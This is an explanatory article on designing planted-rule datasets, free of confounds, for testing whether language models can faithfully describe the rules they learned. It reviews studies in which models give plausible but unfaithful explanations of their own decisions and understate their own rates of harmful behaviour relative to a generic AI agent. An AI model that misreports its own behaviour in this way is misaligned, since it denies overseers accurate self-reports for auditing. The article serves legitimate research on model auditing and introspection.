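# Confound controls for datasets whose labels follow one hidden attribute

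## What a planted-rule dataset is and what can go wrong in it

A planted-rule dataset is a collection of labelled texts in which one property of the text, the planted attribute, decides every label. An experimenter picks the attribute, labels the texts by it, and gives the labelled texts to a large language model (a program trained to predict text, such as GPT-4) without saying what the attribute is. If the model then labels new texts correctly, the experimenter asks it to state the rule, to test whether it can accurately describe its own behaviour.

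In a hypothetical dataset of 960 product reviews, 480 state what the product cost ("I paid $40 for these boots") and have the label A. The other 480 mention no price and have the label B. The planted attribute is "states a price". The labels are bare letters so that they don't hint at the attribute. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long", can push a model towards the feature they name, sometimes more strongly than unambiguous examples do.

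### The experiment from start to finish

The experimenter shows the model some of the reviews with their letters, either as examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on the examples). The experimenter then tests the model on labelling reviews it has not seen, and finally asks it what separates A from B. The model's report is its answer to that question, given freely or chosen from a list.

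Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a more elaborate version in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and +100 for attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. Each decision-maker chose whichever of two options had the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices, without including the weights in the training data. They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights the models were using. Finally, they asked the models to state the weights.

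Two precautions in that design matter for any experiment of this kind. The first is to choose the weights at random, so that a model can't guess them from common preferences. Knowing that most people like high ceilings doesn't help if Macbeth is as likely to hate them. The researchers checked this by asking the models the same questions before fine-tuning, and the answers had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one). The second is to ask for the weights in a fresh conversation, so that a model can't infer them from its own earlier choices.

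### Why researchers plant rules

Developers would like to audit a model by asking it what it has learned. Fine-tuning can give a model unintended habits, and no set of test questions covers every situation where one might appear. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could find bad habits much more easily if models could describe their habits reliably. But current self-reports are often unreliable, and with an ordinary model there is no known answer to check them against. When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check its self-reports against the behaviour they planted.

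Shenoy and colleagues used that key to train an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) then tested the add-on on seven planted behaviours they chose themselves. It described some of them nearly every time. Where it failed, more than 95% of the answers named a wrong behaviour, rather than being blank or a refusal. An auditor without the key would have had no reason to doubt these confident descriptions.

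### Learning from a prompt and learning by fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from a prompt to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. With a prompt, the labelled reviews stay in the model's input while it answers questions, and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and the reviews are no longer in the input when the model answers questions.

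A model with 32 labelled reviews still in its prompt can work out the rule from them when asked, so its answer may not depend on how it did the labelling. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the examples and asked in a fresh conversation, its answer has to come from what it has stored. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested both prompting and fine-tuning with simple rules about words. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used only fine-tuning, for instance to make a model prefer risky bets.

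A model may also learn different things from examples in its prompt than from fine-tuning on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, name first, then asked for the name that went with a description. The model was right nearly every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never after plain fine-tuning on the same sentences. Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 models artificial grammars and found that the two methods led to similar preferences among strings while the models had only half learned a grammar, but that these preferences diverged as the models got better. So the rule a model picks up from a prompt is weak evidence of the rule it would pick up from fine-tuning.

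Balance is also hard to keep in a prompt, because prompts usually hold few examples and a small draw from a well-balanced collection is seldom balanced itself. If half of all A reviews and half of all B reviews were long, a random draw of 16 of each would contain equal numbers of long A's and long B's only about one time in seven.

### The planted rule, the followed rule and the reported rule

The planted rule is the one the experimenter used to assign the labels. The followed rule is the one that describes the labels the model gives to new texts. The reported rule is the one the model states. People confuse these because all three are the same in a successful experiment. A report is faithful if it describes the followed rule, whether or not that rule matches the planted one.

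In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared the planted weights, the weights behind one model's choices and the weights the model reported. They did this at two points in its training, using the same sort of invented decision-makers. At the earlier point, the weights behind the choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights but only 0.25 with the reported weights. At the later point, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Judging by choices alone, the early model looks nearly as good as the later one, but its reports were mostly wrong.

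A smaller model shows the same gap more clearly. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of dishes that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When Agarwal asked what it would leave out that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five after training by imitation, down from 0.48 before any training. But a poor report can come from a poorly chosen question. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model predicted its own behaviour ingredient by ingredient with 87.8% accuracy.

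A model can also accurately report the rule it uses when that rule differs from the planted one. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, showed GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes labelled by a hidden rule, and asked it to state the rule and label the next set. On the simpler family of rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. That figure needs some discounting, because GPT-4 wrote down its rule just before labelling and could simply apply it. By the end of the examples, the stated rule was equivalent to the planted one for only 44.1% of those rules. In one case, the planted rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue" and GPT-4 answered "rectangle or triangle", which gets blue circles wrong but still fitted 93% of the labels it had seen.

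Suppose a model in the review example labels by length. An experimenter who compares its explanation only with the planted rule will mark "A reviews are longer" wrong, although it is faithful, and "A reviews state a price" right, although it misdescribes what the model does.

### How the raw reviews go wrong

Why would a model label by length at all? Suppose the experimenter took the reviews as they came. People who mention what they paid tend to write more, and to complain more. The illustrative counts are:

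| | Over 50 words | 50 words or fewer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (states a price) | 456 | 24 | 336 | 144 |
| B (no price) | 24 | 456 | 144 | 336 |
| Total | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |

Accuracy is the share of texts that a rule labels correctly. The rule "long means A, short means B" is right about the 456 long A's and the 456 short B's:

(456 + 456) / 960 = 912 / 960 = 95%

The rule "negative means A, positive means B" is right about the 336 negative A's and the 336 positive B's:

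(336 + 336) / 960 = 672 / 960 = 70%

These figures mean little without the chance level, which is the accuracy someone could reach without reading the texts. It is 50% when two labels are equally common, but 90% when 90% of the labels are A, since one could answer A every time. A model can also beat chance without using the intended information. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an example from a task that requires judging how a second sentence relates to a first. The task has three equally common labels, so chance is 33.3%, but a classifier that saw only the second sentence reached 61.6%.

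Correlation measures the same relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two labels are equally common and so are the two values of the other property, as they are here, the correlation equals the share of texts the rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong. That gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for length and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for sentiment.

A model that had learned only about length would make around five mistakes on 100 new reviews from the same source, and an experimenter could easily put these down to carelessness. Real review collections can be worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used restaurant reviews deliberately filtered so that every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The two rules give the same label for all 4,038 training examples, so the data don't favour either rule.

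In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games with hidden rules, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of whether the examples are sufficient to identify the rule. Suppose a ranger who is also a prophet needs a large red weapon, and a captain who is also a surgeon needs a short purple one. "Ranger" might then determine the size, the colour or nothing. The researchers choose their examples so that a solver can recover the intended rule.

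This problem has arisen unintentionally in published work on self-report. In one line of experiments, the labels came from a model's internal activity, and researchers took the model's success at predicting them as a sign that it could observe that activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a case where the texts described right and wrong actions and the labels largely followed that distinction. They built new labels that still came from internal activity but were no longer tied to the meaning of the texts, and accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label. The model could therefore have done well on the original labels just by reading the texts.

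### Five nuisance variables and one condition

A nuisance variable is any property of the text or prompt, other than the planted attribute, that should carry no information about the label. One that does carry such information is a confound. Five need attention in almost any dataset of this kind:

- Length is the number of words, and in the raw reviews it is the worst offender.
- Topic is what the text is about. If most of the reviews with a price were about shoes and most of the others about books, "shoes" would stand in for "price".
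- Sentiment is whether the text is favourable or unfavourable.
- Lexical overlap is the sharing of words between texts. Reviews with a price may also share "refund" or "worth", and a model can match a new review to whichever group it shares more words with.
- The label prior is how often each label occurs, together with any preference the model has for one label word before it reads the text. Equal counts of A and B deal with the frequency and leave a liking for the letter A untouched.

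A confound's correlation with the labels does not by itself determine whether a model will use it. Si and colleagues gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples in which sentiment and some other feature, such as length or topic, predicted the labels equally well, then tested them on texts where the two features predicted different labels. Both models generally followed sentiment. Newer models may behave differently, but a 70% sentiment confound is not obviously safer than a 95% length confound if the model already tends to sort by sentiment.

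What the experimenter wants is that knowing a nuisance value should tell nobody anything about the label. As a formula, for every nuisance value c:

P(label = A | c) = P(label = A)

The left side is the proportion of A's among texts with the value c, and the right side is the proportion of A's in the whole dataset, here 480/960 = 0.5. The raw reviews fail badly, with proportions of 456/480 = 0.95 among long reviews, 24/480 = 0.05 among short ones, 0.70 among negative ones and 0.30 among positive ones. Length would pass if 240 of the 480 long reviews were A's and 240 were B's. The equality must also hold for combinations of values, such as long and negative. The label prior needs separate treatment because the frequency of A is itself the right side of the equation, and the equation omits a model's bias toward a letter.

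*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter version of this condition for tests of language understanding, in which no single feature, not even the presence of one word, may shift the odds of a label. A planted-rule dataset cannot meet that standard. Dollar signs, for example, will always be more common in reviews that state a price, and removing that link entirely would mean removing much of what stating a price involves. The condition here covers only the properties that the experimenter has decided should not matter.

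Gardner and colleagues also worked out the effect of biased collection. Suppose A and B are equally common among negative reviews in the world, but the collector discards a fraction r of the negative B's. The proportion of A's among the remaining negative reviews is then 1/(2 − r). This is 0.5 when r = 0, and discarding four in every seven negative B's gives the 70% in the example. The proportion doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting 96,000 in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the same bias.

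## How a confound produces a report that looks correct

A model that sorts the raw reviews by length gets about 95% of the labels right. If it then reports that A reviews state a price, the experiment looks like a success, but the report is false about how the model sorts. This can happen in at least four ways. The model can name the more obvious difference between the groups, guess a likely rule, or choose the option that sounds most like the texts, and a grader can accept an answer that is only close. More than one can happen in the same experiment.

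### The model labels by length and names the price

Suppose the prompt contains 32 of the reviews, and the model labels new reviews by length. When the experimenter asks for the rule, the model can reread the examples, where all 16 A reviews state a price, none of the B reviews does, and one or two reviews may be the wrong length for their label. "States a price" is also easier to put into words than a cutoff at 50 words, and people rarely sort reviews by length on purpose. So the model answers that A reviews state a price, which correctly describes the examples but not how the model labelled the new reviews.

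A fine-tuned model has no examples to reread, but it can still label by one attribute and describe another. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", until it labelled more than 90% of strings correctly under each rule, even when they altered the strings to mislead it. In 200 attempts, the model never managed to state the rule. They suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may only have attached a simple classifier to the last stage of the model's computation. That would produce the right labels but leave the model with nothing to describe.

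When Atkinson and colleagues switched off their model's fine-tuned additions layer by layer, the later version, whose reports were mostly right, reacted five or six layers sooner than the earlier one. This is some evidence that a model can report a preference only once training has moved the relevant information to a place where the report can use it.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) points out that models' explanations often sound plausible but may have no connection to the computation behind the decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, offer one estimate of how often this happens. They gave models from four families a series of choices between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight each model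 gave to each attribute. On 100 new problems, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that the models said had mattered most agreed with the weights only 61.0% of the time.

The gap was widest when GPT-5-nano chose between software products without extended reasoning. The weights predicted 86.5% of its choices but agreed with only 36.8% of its explanations. An experimenter would have trouble spotting the wrong explanations by reading them, because they nearly always named a sensible attribute. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in only 0.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since the weights are estimates and two attributes may have contributed almost equally to a choice.

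Confounds seem to make this worse. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems with written working. When one of the numbers in a problem was a strong clue to the solution, the models relied more on skipping steps, so the written working was a poorer guide to how they had reached the answer. Length is the same kind of clue in 95% of the raw reviews.

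### The model guesses a likely rule

A model can also state the planted rule by guessing, without drawing on how it labelled the data. Most people asked what separates two groups of product reviews would first guess that one is positive and the other negative. If the planted attribute were sentiment, a model that sorted by length could make the same guess and be marked correct. Price is a less obvious guess, but it would still take only a few tries.

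*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Ryd, 2026) describes an accidental example. Ryd trained two fairly small models to do tasks without writing out any reasoning. In one task, the model was given two symbols and had to look up a number for each in a table, add the numbers, and find the colour that matched the sum in a second table. The instructions never mentioned adding. After training, the model correctly explained the rule a substantial fraction of the time, which looked like self-knowledge. But it had guessed the same rule about as often before any training, presumably because adding is an obvious thing to do with two numbers. Another task was an invented board game in which a piece could capture only from certain squares. Both models learned to play it, but neither could state its rules correctly.

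General knowledge also accounts for much of what models say about their habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six labs to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. Even when models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was compared with other models' predictions about themselves. If a planted habit is typical of AI assistants, such as excessive caution, a model could therefore name it without any special knowledge of itself.

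The guesses also tend to be flattering. For harmful behaviours, the models estimated their own rates at 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI agent. An experimenter who plants a flattering rule in one model and an unflattering rule in another may therefore find a difference in reporting that is unrelated to how well either model knows its rule.

Information in the texts can have the same effect. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model was given a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict whether its internal activity leaned towards what it had learned or towards the statement. Researchers again took success as a sign of self-observation. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and it predicted the answer at least as well as the models did.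 In one comparison using Google's Gemma 3, the classifier was 57% accurate and the model 48%. Both accuracies are modest given that there were three possible answers, but the classifier had only the names, so it could not have been observing the model's internal activity.

An experimenter can catch this kind of guessing by also asking the question before training, as Plunkett and colleagues did. A later section describes other checks.

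### The correct option sounds like the reviews

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can answer them correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the options are "A reviews say what the product cost" and "A reviews say how the product arrived". The A reviews are full of words like "paid", "cost" and "$40", so a model can choose the correct option by matching words, whatever it used to label the reviews. Adding the option "A reviews are longer" would be of limited help, because long reviews seldom contain the word "long". Leaving it out is worse, because a model that sorted by length, and could otherwise report doing so, would have no accurate option to choose.

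Sherburn and colleagues raise the possibility of matching by similarity, and some of their results fit it. They gave their fine-tuned GPT-3 two options for each rule, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. These are some of its scores:

| Planted rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Contains two given words | 83.7% |
| Contains a given word at least a certain number of times | 77.3% |
| Starts with a given word | 32.4% |
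| Does not contain a given word | 16.5% |
| Does not start with a given word | 8.3% |

Random guessing would score near 50% on every row. To score 8.3%, a model must consistently choose the wrong option. If GPT-3 tended to pick options that affirm the presence of a word over options that deny it, that would explain the very low scores on the negated rules and some of the high scores. In that case, 83.7% would be weak evidence that the model could identify its rule. This tendency doesn't explain the score for "starts with" as well, so GPT-3 probably had others too. GPT-4 chose correctly every time on the three rules it labelled best, but it had the examples in its prompt.

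A missing option can also mislead researchers when the question is not formally multiple choice. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment at Anthropic in which a researcher added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injection. Every trial was either normal or injected, so "something was injected" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would still have been right about the injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards the concept without an injection. Four openly available models often reported an injection on those trials too, even though the instructions asked them to distinguish the two.

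### The grader accepts a near miss

Free-form answers need a grader, often another language model, to compare each answer with the planted rule. Suppose the rule is that A reviews state a price, but the model has instead learned that they contain a dollar sign. The dollar sign is a proxy, a simpler property that agrees with the planted attribute on nearly all the texts. When the model's output is "A reviews mention dollar amounts", a lenient grader accepts it as a paraphrase of "states a price".

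The two rules can give different labels, though. "Cost me forty euros" states a price without a dollar sign, and "saved me $200 in repairs" has a dollar sign but not the product's price. In this case the report is faithful, but the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model learned the planted rule. Vaguer answers cause more trouble, because "A reviews talk about money" could describe a model that uses prices, dollar signs or complaints about value, and a grader that accepts it can't tell which. A later section covers proxies that share the attribute's wording.

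Sherburn and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4, against human judgments of 78 answers and found it about 95% accurate, which was good enough for detecting large improvements, as they intended. But a grader probably makes more mistakes on near misses than on wild guesses, which are much easier to reject. For the rule "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", one model answered that the text repeats "bat" and contains "bat". A text that contains "bat" exactly twice fits this answer but breaks the rule. If near misses like this are common, an overall accuracy of 95% is a poor guide to the grader's accuracy on the cases that matter most.

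### A true report counts as a failure

The opposite mistake is to record a truthful answer as a failure of self-knowledge, for example when a model that sorts by length outputs "A reviews are longer."

*UNBOX* (2026) shows how this happens with image classifiers. The method describes in words what makes a classifier choose a category, without access to its training data or internal workings. In one widely used classifier, the category "snorkel" often responded to water, waves or sea animals more than to the snorkel itself, and "space bar" may respond to someone typing at a keyboard. Descriptions of these responses score poorly when the benchmark compares them with the intended concept, and *UNBOX* warns that some of its low scores may come from accurate descriptions of a biased classifier.

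Sherburn and colleagues tried to guard against this. They decided to count an answer as correct if it differed from the planted rule but described the model's labels on a wide range of texts. They then read hundreds of answers by hand and found none like this. Every answer was either the planted rule or a rule that contradicted the examples. This is reassuring about their scores, but it may be largely due to their texts, which were mostly strings of five unrelated words that have no sentiment and hardly vary in length. A model could label product reviews correctly using many more alternative rules.

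### One hundred models graded twice

The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 models on the raw reviews and keeps those that label at least 90% of new reviews correctly. Length agrees with the label 95% of the time, so all 100 pass. In this illustrative case, 40 of them follow the planted attribute and 60 follow length. The experimenter then asks each one for its rule:

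| Rule the labels follow | Models | Report price | Report length | Report something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a price | 40 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Length | 60 | 33 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 12 | 21 |

Graded against the planted rule, every model that reports price is correct:

(34 + 33) / 100 = 67%

Graded against behaviour, a report is correct if it names the rule that the model's own labels follow:

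(34 + 12) / 100 = 46%

The first score wrongly accepts 33 reports and wrongly rejects 12, which accounts for the 21-point difference. Almost half of the 67 reports it accepts are false. A reader of the results would see only 100 accurate models, about two thirds of which appear to describe correctly what they are doing.

The planted-rule score is also a bad training target. If the experimenter trained these models by rewarding them for naming the planted rule, all 100 might learn to say "price". The score would rise from 67% to 100%, but the share of faithful reports would fall from 46% to 40%, because the 12 models that had truthfully reported length would now say "price" instead.

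A stricter accuracy filter helps a little. About a quarter of the time, a model that follows length exactly would still label at least 97 out of 100 new reviews correctly, and a model that follows the price will also make some mistakes. If the confound always agreed with the label, no filter based on such reviews could distinguish the two models.

### Which property a model learns

The split between 40 and 60 was made up for the example. A real model could follow the price, the length or some other attribute. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which traces unwanted habits of models back to their training data, notes that a model might respond to anything from a detail of formatting to a concept such as "companies that make language models". To search for the cause, its method has a language model list ten attributes of every training prompt.

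A study from August 2026 narrowed the question to two properties at a time. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did part of the work, while humans chose the experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers defined 37 features of text, each with two possible values. Some were conspicuous, such as whether the text was in Spanish or English, or whether it was all in capitals. Others were matters of style or content, such as whether the text was confident or hedged, or truthful or false. Still others were small planted marks, such as a single occurrence of the word "walnut".

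Each experiment combined two features that each had two values. For language and code, the four combinations are Spanish code, English code, Spanish prose and English prose. The researchers trained a model to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, so both features predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on the other two combinations. If the model answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, it has learned to label by language, and if it does the reverse, it has learned to label by whether the text is code. These test texts are called conflict items because the two features predict different labels for them. In the review example, the conflict items are short reviews with a price and long reviews without one.

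The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions, for example pairing Spanish with code and then with prose, which made 1,326 contests. They used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for most of the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the texts from a shared pool of topics, so that topic did not predict the label, and a short program added features such as capital letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each text for its two features separately.

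The researchers wanted one number for each feature that would predict who wins. They started with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with one feature over the other. A value of 0 means even odds, 2 means odds of about 7 to 1, and 5 means about 148 to 1. For features f and g, they averaged the log-odds in favour of f over the two test cells to get a difference D(f, g). They then looked for strengths s such that, for all pairs as nearly as possible,

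D(f, g) = s(f) − s(g)

Chess ratings work this way. Each player has one number, and the expected result depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. If length had a strength of 3 and stating a price a strength of 1 (illustrative figures), a model trained on long A's and short B's would favour length over stating a price by about 7 to 1 on the conflict items.

One number per feature, its strength, was nearly enough to predict which feature in a pair would win. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. But the two methods often ranked features differently, so a probe's preferences are a poor guide to what a model will learn from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning ranking carried over fairly well to four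 other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. When the examples were in the prompt, the ranking was only roughly similar and the preferences were much weaker, but this result is not very informative because the small model could hardly do the task that way.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits for letters, as in "l33t"), which show up in almost every word of a text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, a model trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths grouped an unemotional passage with the truthful texts, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false. The passage claimed, among other things, that underground engines cause the tides. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model gave more weight to all of these features, especially harmfulness.

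The direction of the correlation sometimes mattered too. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned to tell them apart by mood. When the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, the model learned to tell the texts apart by confidence, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Helping the weaker feature

The researchers tried several ways to make a model learn the feature it would otherwise rely on less. The simplest was to name that feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contain. In most cases this made a fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, although naming some of the strongest features made the model rely on them less. It barely affected the probes. This remedy is useless in a planted-rule experiment, because naming the attribute gives away the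 answer.

Counterexamples are more promising. These are training texts from the conflict cells, which the researchers labelled by the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the training data made little difference. A large dataset therefore has an advantage even if its collection is biased. The raw collection of 960 reviews has 48 conflict items, 24 short A's and 24 long B's. A collection of 96,000 with the same bias would have 4,800. The correlation between length and label would still be 0.90, but a fine-tuned model would have many more counterexamples from which to learn the price. A prompt with 32 reviews would typically have only one or two conflict items.

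The researchers also trained on three of the four cells, again with labels that followed the weaker feature. For the reviews, this would mean adding many short reviews with a price but still no long reviews without one. Adding the third cell shifted nearly every pair towards the weaker feature, usually by 10 to 20 units of log-odds, and the model then labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. This stopped working when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7, and most failures involved features like lying. When the stronger feature was leetspeak, the third cell had almost no effect.

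Making the weaker feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, changed the winner in 58% of near-ties with fine-tuning but did not overturn clear wins.

When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs collapsed, and the model gave the same label to nearly every text. An accuracy filter would catch those runs. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned, and the filter would not catch that. So an experimenter who establishes that one model follows the price can't assume that the next one will too. A split like the 40 and 60 above could come from a single dataset.

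### How reliable the ranking is

The researchers rate the study's rigour slightly below that of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They did not review the code in detail. One of them thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry is the generated texts, which they only spot-checked.

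The researchers matched the length of the texts in the test cells but not in the training cells. If emotional texts were longer than flat ones in training, a model could have learned length instead of either intended feature. Length would then have been no help on the test texts, and the run would have looked like a weak or mixed preference. When the researchers checked, length predicted the winning feature 53% of the time, barely better than chance. It is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking as a whole, although it may have affected individual contests.

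The general pattern seems believable despite all this, partly because it agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 favoured sentiment. The exact strengths are less reliable, as are any predictions for a frontier model, since most of the results come from a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Subtle attributes need stricter controls

How much confounding a dataset can tolerate depends on how easily a model picks up the hidden attribute. If A reviews were in Spanish and B reviews in English, a moderate correlation with length would probably do little harm, because language is much easier to pick up than length. But if the A reviews came from people lying about having used the product, even a modest leftover correlation with sentiment could decide what the model learns. Models in the feature-strength study picked up tone and first-person voice more readily than lying, and often still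 did after the researchers added a third cell. The experimenter needs all four cells for every important nuisance variable, and crossing, the subject of the next section, provides them.

It is harder to predict how readily a model would learn whether a review states a price. A price takes up only a few words, while length and sentiment belong to the whole text, but fine-tuned models picked up small planted marks more readily than their internal activity would have suggested. The experimenter can test this in a pilot run by fine-tuning a model on long reviews with a price and short reviews without one, then checking how it labels the two kinds of conflict item, long reviews without a price and short reviews with one. Repeating the run a few times would help, because when two attributes were nearly tied, the one the model followed often changed.

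The most worrying attributes are hard to learn from examples but easy to put into words. A model that sorted reviews entirely by tone could still produce the report "The A reviewers are lying", because that is a natural description of a group of suspicious reviews. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice are all attributes of this kind, and they are also among the habits developers would most like models to report.

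## Balancing topic, sentiment and label frequency

Nearly all the long reviews in the raw collection state a price, so length predicts the label. Crossing removes that link by including equal numbers of A's and B's for every combination of nuisance values. Half of the long reviews then state a price, as do half of the long, negative reviews about shoes.

### Building the grid

The experimenter lists the nuisance variables that might correlate with the label before anyone writes or collects a text. Someone who has already read the texts will be tempted to list only the properties that look balanced, and finding a confound late usually means discarding texts. Length belongs on every such list. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines how models learn a link between length and label from the examples in a prompt.

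Each variable then needs a few values, defined clearly enough that two readers would sort the same review the same way. "Negative" might mean that the reviewer would not buy the product again. Reviews that are half praise and half complaint fit neither value, so the experimenter leaves them out.

In the illustrative dataset, the variables are topic (shoes, books, headphones or kettles), sentiment (negative or positive) and length (short, medium or long). Together with the two values of the planted attribute, they make

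4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 cells

and 960 reviews fill these cells with 20 each. One cell holds the short, negative reviews of shoes that state a price, and its partner holds the short, negative reviews of shoes that don't. If the grid is filled correctly, the illustrative counts are:

| Reviews that share | A (states a price) | B (no price) |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | 120 | 120 |
| One sentiment | 240 | 240 |
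| One length band | 160 | 160 |
| One topic and one sentiment | 60 | 60 |
| One topic, one sentiment and one length band | 20 | 20 |

These counts should come from the finished texts, because a writer trying to write a negative review may produce a lukewarm one. Someone who doesn't know the intended values should sort the reviews again, and the experimenter should replace any that end up in the wrong cell.

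### When there are too many cells to fill

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of values it can take. Also balancing whether a review mentions delivery gives 96 cells with 10 reviews each. Adding whether the reviewer is a returning customer gives 192 cells with 5 each. Seven such yes-or-no variables would give 6,144 cells, most of them empty.

One way to reduce the number of cells is to hold a variable constant. If all the reviews are about headphones, topic can't predict the label, but the result may hold only for headphones. Another way is to merge values. Using two length bands instead of three would cut the 48 cells to 32, but reviews labeled A could then be longer than those labeled B within the wider band.

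The combinations also don't have to be equally common, as long as each one has equal numbers of A's and B's. If nobody can write a convincing short, negative kettle review that states a price, the experimenter can drop that cell and the matching cell without a price, and the remaining 920 reviews will still be balanced.

Balancing a natural collection by discarding the surplus loses much more data. The raw reviews include only 24 short A's and 24 long B's, so balancing length alone would keep 24 reviews in each of four cells and discard the other 864. Balancing sentiment as well would leave about 56 reviews, if length and sentiment are unrelated within each label.

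The experimenter can leave the remaining variables to chance, for example by planning each review and then tossing a coin to decide whether it will state a price. Everything settled before the toss is then independent of the label, but only on average. If half of all reviews have some property, its share among 480 A's will typically differ from its share among 480 B's by about 3 percentage points. In a prompt with 16 of each, the typical difference is about 18 points. Sentiment shouldn't be left to chance even in a large fine-tuning set, because the models in earlier studies followed it so readily.

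### Why balancing one variable at a time is not enough

People might mention a price mainly when they complain at length about an expensive mistake or briefly praise a bargain. Here is an extreme version, with illustrative counts and only two lengths:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 240 A, 0 B | 0 A, 240 B |
| Short | 0 A, 240 B | 240 A, 0 B |

Length alone is uninformative, and so is sentiment:

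P(A | long) = 240/480 = 0.5

P(A | negative) = 240/480 = 0.5

But together they give the label away:

P(A | long, negative) = 240/240 = 1

A model could label every review correctly without ever looking for a price.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an even smaller example with only four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word is informative, but a model can memorise the four pairs. It would then get "not very good" wrong, because that phrase contains "very good".

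So the condition has to cover combinations. For every combination of nuisance values c₁, c₂, …, cₖ that occurs in the dataset:

P(label = A | c₁, c₂, …, cₖ) = P(label = A)

The 48-cell grid has three nuisance variables, and both sides of the joint condition equal 20/40 = 0.5. A dataset that meets this condition also passes the test for each variable alone, because the share of A's among long reviews is an average over the combinations that include "long". A dataset can pass each of those tests and still fail the joint condition, as the table above shows.

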